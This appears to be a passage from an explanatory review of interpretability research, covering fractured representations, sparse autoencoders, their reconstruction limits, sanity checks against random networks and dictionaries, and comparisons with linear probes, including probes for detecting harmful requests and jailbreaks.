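This experiment changed the representation directly, and generalisation came up to 12 times sooner. It is weaker evidence about readable neurons, because the version that made individual neurons more regular helped least, and without weight decay only one of its eight runs generalised. A compressing network with fixed random weights also reduced the median to 41,000 steps for a layer's neurons and 33,000 for its attention weights, so part of the benefit comes from any pressure towards a few dimensions. The comparison counts training steps but not the extra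 computation for the second network. Every run without the penalty also generalised eventually, so the experiment shows an effect on speed, not on final accuracy.

### From one skull to large models

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that large models have fractured representations too, and that these make the models worse at generalising, especially where data are scarce. Their evidence is mostly inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, an image generator from OpenAI could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but could not draw an ape's hand with one.

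Such errors suggest that the model does not apply one general procedure everywhere, but they don't show why. The image generator might have a general idea of an extra thumb but be bad at drawing apes' hands. Kumar and colleagues also note that GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake with the animals, which could mean either that its procedures for adding have become unified or that it has enough separate ones to cover every case. If correct answers are compatible with fracture, behaviour alone can't refute the hypothesis, and researchers have to look inside the models to test it.

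The evidence from inside networks is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which a model trained on the board game Othello relied on many narrow rules, such as one that applied only after a move on a particular square. Sheppard and colleagues call the evidence on language models contradictory, and cite orderly arrangements that other researchers have found for days of the week, colours and counting. They suggest that representations of topics with plenty of data may become unified while others stay fractured. Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, gives a philosophical argument for a similar view, that training usually finds a patchwork solution first and there is little pressure to unify it once predictions are good enough.

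The link to generalisation has some support in language models. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, reports that entanglement, measured with simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, is a reliable sign that the model depends on harmful shortcuts. These classifiers use the whole representation, so the result provides little evidence about whether single neurons are interpretable.

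Sheppard and colleagues suggest that training a model to be more interpretable might also make it more capable, but they do not equate hard-to-read representations with bad ones. They say they are not claiming that polysemantic neurons are associated with fractured representations. A network may be hard to interpret because it relies on many unrelated special cases, or because it has learned good concepts that people do not share, and they say that no theory can yet distinguish the two.

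## Extracting readable features after training

Even if training mixes a network's features, it may be possible to separate them afterwards. This doesn't change the network, so its accuracy stays the same. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions.

Bricken and colleagues turned to this method after failing to train language models with readable neurons. In one experiment, they let only one neuron be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a model that has one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own word. If the neuron is active in only one context, the model can predict that context's word perfectly, but in the other contexts it can only give three words a probability of ⅓ each. Its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron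 is active in two contexts, the model can always narrow the next word to two equally likely options, which lowers the loss to ln 2, or 0.69. An autoencoder instead minimises squared error, which need not favour this kind of polysemanticity.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be a layer's activations for one input. The dictionary has a fixed number of features, usually many times the number of neurons, and the autoencoder processes $x$ in two steps:

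1. The encoder gives each feature an activation, $f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$.
2. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its activation and adds up the results, together with a constant list $c$, to rebuild the input: $\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i d_i$.

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

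The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which encourages the autoencoder to use few features for each input. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) includes the length of each direction in the penalty because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the activations small and the directions long.

Many later versions replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. With either method, the autoencoder learns features that researchers did not specify in advance, and they describe each one afterwards from the inputs that activate it.

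### Three features in two neurons

In a small example, two neurons represent cars, cats and ships in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for a car, (−0.5, 0.87) for a cat and (−0.5, −0.87) for a ship. Both neurons are polysemantic. The first goes up for cars and down for cats and ships, and the second goes up for cats and down for ships. The table shows an autoencoder that uses these three directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with all constants at zero.

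| Picture | Neurons | Encoder before ReLU (car, cat, ship) | Features | Rebuilt neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cat | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Ship | (−0.5, −0.87) | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| Car and cat | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) |

The autoencoder recovers each single object exactly, which no rotation of the two neurons could do. For the car with a cat, it finds the right features but at half their strength, so part of the activation is missing from the reconstruction.

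Reconstruction alone would not be enough to find these features. Because the three directions add up to zero, feature activations of (2, 1, 1) would rebuild the car picture as well as (1, 0, 0), but with four times the penalty. The penalty also helps training find the right directions. A dictionary of the three opposite directions could also rebuild every picture, but it would need two features for a car, which would double the penalty.

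This works because the pictures usually show one object. If cars and cats always appeared together, the autoencoder would learn a single "car-and-cat" feature, because using one direction for the pair would be sparser than using two. The features it finds therefore depend on the data as well as on the network.

The penalty also shrinks feature values. For a car, the total loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest when $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the car feature comes out at 0.9 instead of 1. A top-k rule avoids this shrinkage but fixes the number of features in advance. With $k = 1$, it would miss one of the two animals or vehicles in the last row.

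### What the first large dictionaries contained

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion examples of the layer's activations, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely.

One of its features responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Anyone who looked only at individual neurons would have missed the feature, because its direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity is most similar to it responds to many non-English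 languages.

To compare features with neurons more generally, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, blindly rated the interpretability of 162 features and neurons. The examples came from the whole range of each one's activation, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when only their strongest activations are examined. A rating above 8 meant quite interpretable, and a rating of 0 meant that Jermyn could not even guess what was represented. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Jermyn was the only rater and helped write the paper, which limits the evidence, but the gap is very large. The gap was smaller in an automated test, in which Anthropic's model Claude used a description of each feature or neuron to pick out the words it made more likely. Claude was correct 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

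Templeton and colleagues then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Many of the features responded to the same concept in several languages and in both text and images.

One feature responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to other errors in code, such as dividing by zero. When the researchers made the feature strongly active, the model reported an error in correct code. When they set it far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the error. Describing the feature as representing code errors therefore matches its effect on the model as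 well as what activates it.

The evidence about typical features is weaker. Another Claude model rated how well the activating text matched the descriptions of four features, which were chosen because they were easy to interpret. The match was close for strong activations and looser for weak ones. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million features that were.

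The method spread quickly once outside researchers no longer had to train their own autoencoders. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a free set of autoencoders for every layer of two of Google's open models. By 2026, researchers had found that many neurons could be interpreted directly, which weakened the original motive for the method. Many researchers working on autoencoders now ask whether the features belong to the network at all, and whether the usual scores would show when they don't.

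### Separating features in vision networks

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron. Earlier researchers had found neurons for curves at many angles, but some angles had no neuron. The autoencoders found features for several of these missing angles, which the network had represented across combinations of neurons.

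The autoencoder also separated some polysemantic neurons, including one that responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split this neuron mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. As Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the mixed feature weakened and the other two strengthened. This fits the idea that the mixed feature was a mistake of the autoencoder, but it also shows that the result depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples.

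Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, tested the same idea on people. They took 80 neurons from throughout a ResNet-50 and found the 300 images that most activated each one. For each set, they used matrix factorisation, a different method of learning a dictionary, to express the layer's activations as sums of ten directions with no negative values. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants then did Zimmermann and colleagues' forced-choice task for either the original neuron or the direction. The three experiments included 393 people who passed the attention checks.

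| Experiment | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Weak examples matched to the strong ones by category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Photographs combined with synthetic images | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The network is the same in both columns, so its accuracy cannot explain the difference. The improvement was greatest in the deepest layers. Removing a direction also usually affected the network's output more than removing a neuron, so the directions played a part in the network's computation as well as summarising the images.

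Colin and colleagues designed their second experiment to prevent people from answering by elimination. The gap was nearly twice as large as in the first, but the change was not statistically significant. They caution that the task measures whether a set of images looks coherent, which is easier than understanding a feature. They also tested only the most prominent of the ten directions for each neuron, so the other nine may be harder to read.

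Both studies suggest that a network with unreadable neurons is not necessarily unreadable. They also affect how to interpret the negative correlation across 835 vision networks, since a more accurate network could have less readable neurons but equally readable directions.

### Readable features from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers that had the same average and spread, so the resulting networks had learned nothing. The researchers then trained autoencoders on both the original and the random networks, had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and tested whether the descriptions identified the tokens that activated each feature.

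In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the two sets of scores overlapped across the layers. Scores fell close to chance only when the researchers gave the model fresh random noise in place of each token.

Part of the explanation may be that language is already sparse, because most concepts are absent from any given sentence. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active features and $D$ holds their directions. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into $(WD)z$, which contains the same few features in new directions. An autoencoder can find these features even though the layer is untrained. Tests on small artificial networks suggested that random layers might also make their inputs sparser.

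The high scores are partly justified, because a feature that responds to the word "file" is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything about files. But an average score doesn't distinguish such a feature from one that responds to errors in code. To look for this difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained networks, while features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

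Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check by shuffling their model's weights. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and they couldn't make much sense of the others. They also point out that the autoencoder is trained without information about how later layers use a feature. If a feature's effect on the output matches its description, as with the Arabic feature, the match must come from the network.

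### Dictionaries that are partly random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and made the autoencoder partly random. In one version, the decoder's directions started at random and could move only slightly. In other versions, either the directions or the encoder's weights stayed fixed at their random starting values.

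The partly random autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions predicted activations, and 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept from one feature. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of changing one fact while preserving others, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there. So a good score, even on a test that intervenes on the network, may not show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

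The best-performing version was only partly random, because training could turn its directions by up to 37 degrees from their starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). A direction turned that far can reach a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature that was at right angles to its starting point. The encoder could also learn when to activate each direction. This version explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary autoencoder and 58% for a version with completely fixed directions.

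Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data whose true features they knew. Each example combined about 20 of 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in language, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance. But three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth type, which applied a top-k rule to each example, recovered 43%.

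When all the features were equally common, the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered only 3 of the 3,200. The same mixed data were almost completely separable, so the failures came from the autoencoders. Real activations are harder to separate, because their features are not independent and nobody knows how many there are.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies a similar check to the benchmarks. It compares ordinary autoencoders with deliberately damaged ones and with an oracle that has the true directions and activations of the 4,096 features the autoencoders are expected to learn. A useful benchmark should rank the oracle highest and the damaged versions lowest.

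### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder can explain only the part of the activation that it reconstructs. Bricken and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance remained when they replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction. Their 4,096 features preserved 79% of the layer's contribution. For example, if deleting the layer raised the loss by 1.0, using the reconstruction would raise it by 0.21. An autoencoder with 32 times as many features preserved 94.5%.

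The remaining error can therefore be reduced, but doing so makes the explanation longer. The larger dictionary has 256 features for every neuron. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features, so each further gain would require more of them. They also warn that the 79% is not the share of the layer that people understand, since some features are hard to interpret.

An autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activations can omit useful information. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained classifiers to detect harmful requests to a language model. Those trained on the reconstruction did worse on unfamiliar kinds of request than those trained on the original activations. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues report that the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

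Using an autoencoder does not reduce the accuracy of the network people use, because the reconstruction replaces the network's activations only during the test. However, the explanation it gives is incomplete. Networks designed to be readable, such as the language models with sparse weights, perform worse or need more compute than ordinary networks.

### Simple classifiers on practical tasks

If autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, their features should help to detect those concepts, especially in new situations. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful features is less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines. They compared classifiers, known as probes, trained on the features with ordinary methods trained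 on the full activations.

Researchers don't know in advance which method will work best on a task, so Kantamneni and colleagues simulated choosing one. For each task, they picked the method that did best on a validation set and measured its performance on separate test data. They did this with and without the autoencoder among the options. They chose the autoencoder on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it slightly lowered average performance. It also brought no average gain when training examples were few or unevenly divided between the two answers.

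The autoencoder also gave no advantage when some training labels were wrong, whereas sparse autoencoder features did help with wrong labels in the ResNet-18 experiments in *Beyond Interpretability*. The networks, tasks and amounts of noise all differed, so the benefit in vision may be real but not general.

On eight tasks, the test data differed systematically from the training data, for instance by being in another language. Features often generalised worse than the full activations, though the researchers had hoped for the opposite. They could sometimes see why from the features' descriptions. A probe for the phrase "living room" used one feature for living rooms and another for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature with the most relevant description improved performance on the changed data.

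Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern with harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. No single autoencoder feature could separate the training examples. About 20 features together worked on familiar kinds of request but did clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

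These comparisons favour probes in one respect, because a probe learns from labelled examples of exactly the concept it has to detect. An autoencoder learns without labels, so it can find things that nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues used autoencoder features to notice accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. But Kantamneni and colleagues gained similar insights into their own datasets with simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, adds that an autoencoder's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

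The linear probe found a direction that detected harmful intent almost perfectly, so the autoencoders' failure on these tasks does not mean that the model's representation was hopelessly tangled. Smith and colleagues say that the direction could be a single concept that the autoencoder missed, or a blend of many concepts. If it is a blend, the probe would be a good detector but would not show how the model recognises harm.

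### How many features there should be

Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that researchers should judge a dictionary as a whole. Ideally, its features correspond one-to-one with concepts, every feature is used, and only a few are active on any input.

These aims conflict when the dictionary is the wrong size. If a layer represents ten concepts and the dictionary has eight features, either the dictionary leaves out some concepts or some features cover more than one, so it cannot be both complete and monosemantic. With twelve features, either some go unused or some duplicate others. This is a counting argument, not an experimental result, and it assumes that the layer represents a definite number of concepts.

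That assumption is doubtful. Bricken and colleagues' 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. Their 4,096-feature dictionary had three, and their 16,384-feature dictionary had many more. The smallest dictionary combined related cases into one broad feature that people could still describe, much as the smaller versions of Cammarata's vision network had one neuron for many kinds of car. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that whether such a feature counts as monosemantic depends on the level of detail.

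In more than 600 autoencoders, Zhang and Wang also found that descriptions predicted activation slightly less well for the most dominant quarter of features than for the rest. A feature's dominance is its average share of the total feature activation. They gave a language model a feature's description and three passages that activated the feature weakly, moderately and strongly, and asked it to order the passages by activation strength. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the dominant features and 64.1% for the others, compared with one time in six for random guessing.

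The difference is small, and two of the seven types of autoencoder did not show it. But an average that counts every feature equally will slightly overstate how readable the active parts of a dictionary are. Dominant features were also more often near-duplicates. In one autoencoder, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessive words such as "whose". They were rarely active together, and a person reading their descriptions would expect two different functions, but they had similar directions and similar effects on the model's predictions.

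### Comparing models on one scale

The Arabic feature involves many neurons, has a clear description and affects predictions as the description suggests. This one example is enough to show that people can understand at least part of a network whose neurons look mixed. Such examples do not show how much of a network people can understand this way, or whether that share falls as networks improve.

Answering that requires comparing features from several models on one scale, but the usual scores are not suitable. In Heap and colleagues' experiment, scores rose with model size for random networks as well as trained ones. The dictionaries grew along with the models, which may have made their features more specific and easier to identify. A higher score for a larger trained model would therefore not show that it had learned more readable features. Comparing each model with a random network of the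 same size would help separate the effect of training from that of size.

The autoencoders would also have to explain the same share of each model. If one explained 90% of a small model and another explained 70% of a large one, the large model might look more readable only because the reconstruction left out its hardest parts. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the 2026 study of six vision networks, comes closest to the comparison needed. It had people judge features from every network on the same tasks, but its autoencoders explained more of some networks than of others.

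Researchers could also match individual features across models. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model that differed from the first only in its random starting weights. Both models had a feature for Arabic script, and the activations of the two features had a correlation of 0.91. Researchers could use the same procedure on models that differ in how well they generalise, to see whether the better model has the same features, finer versions of them, or features that nobody can describe.
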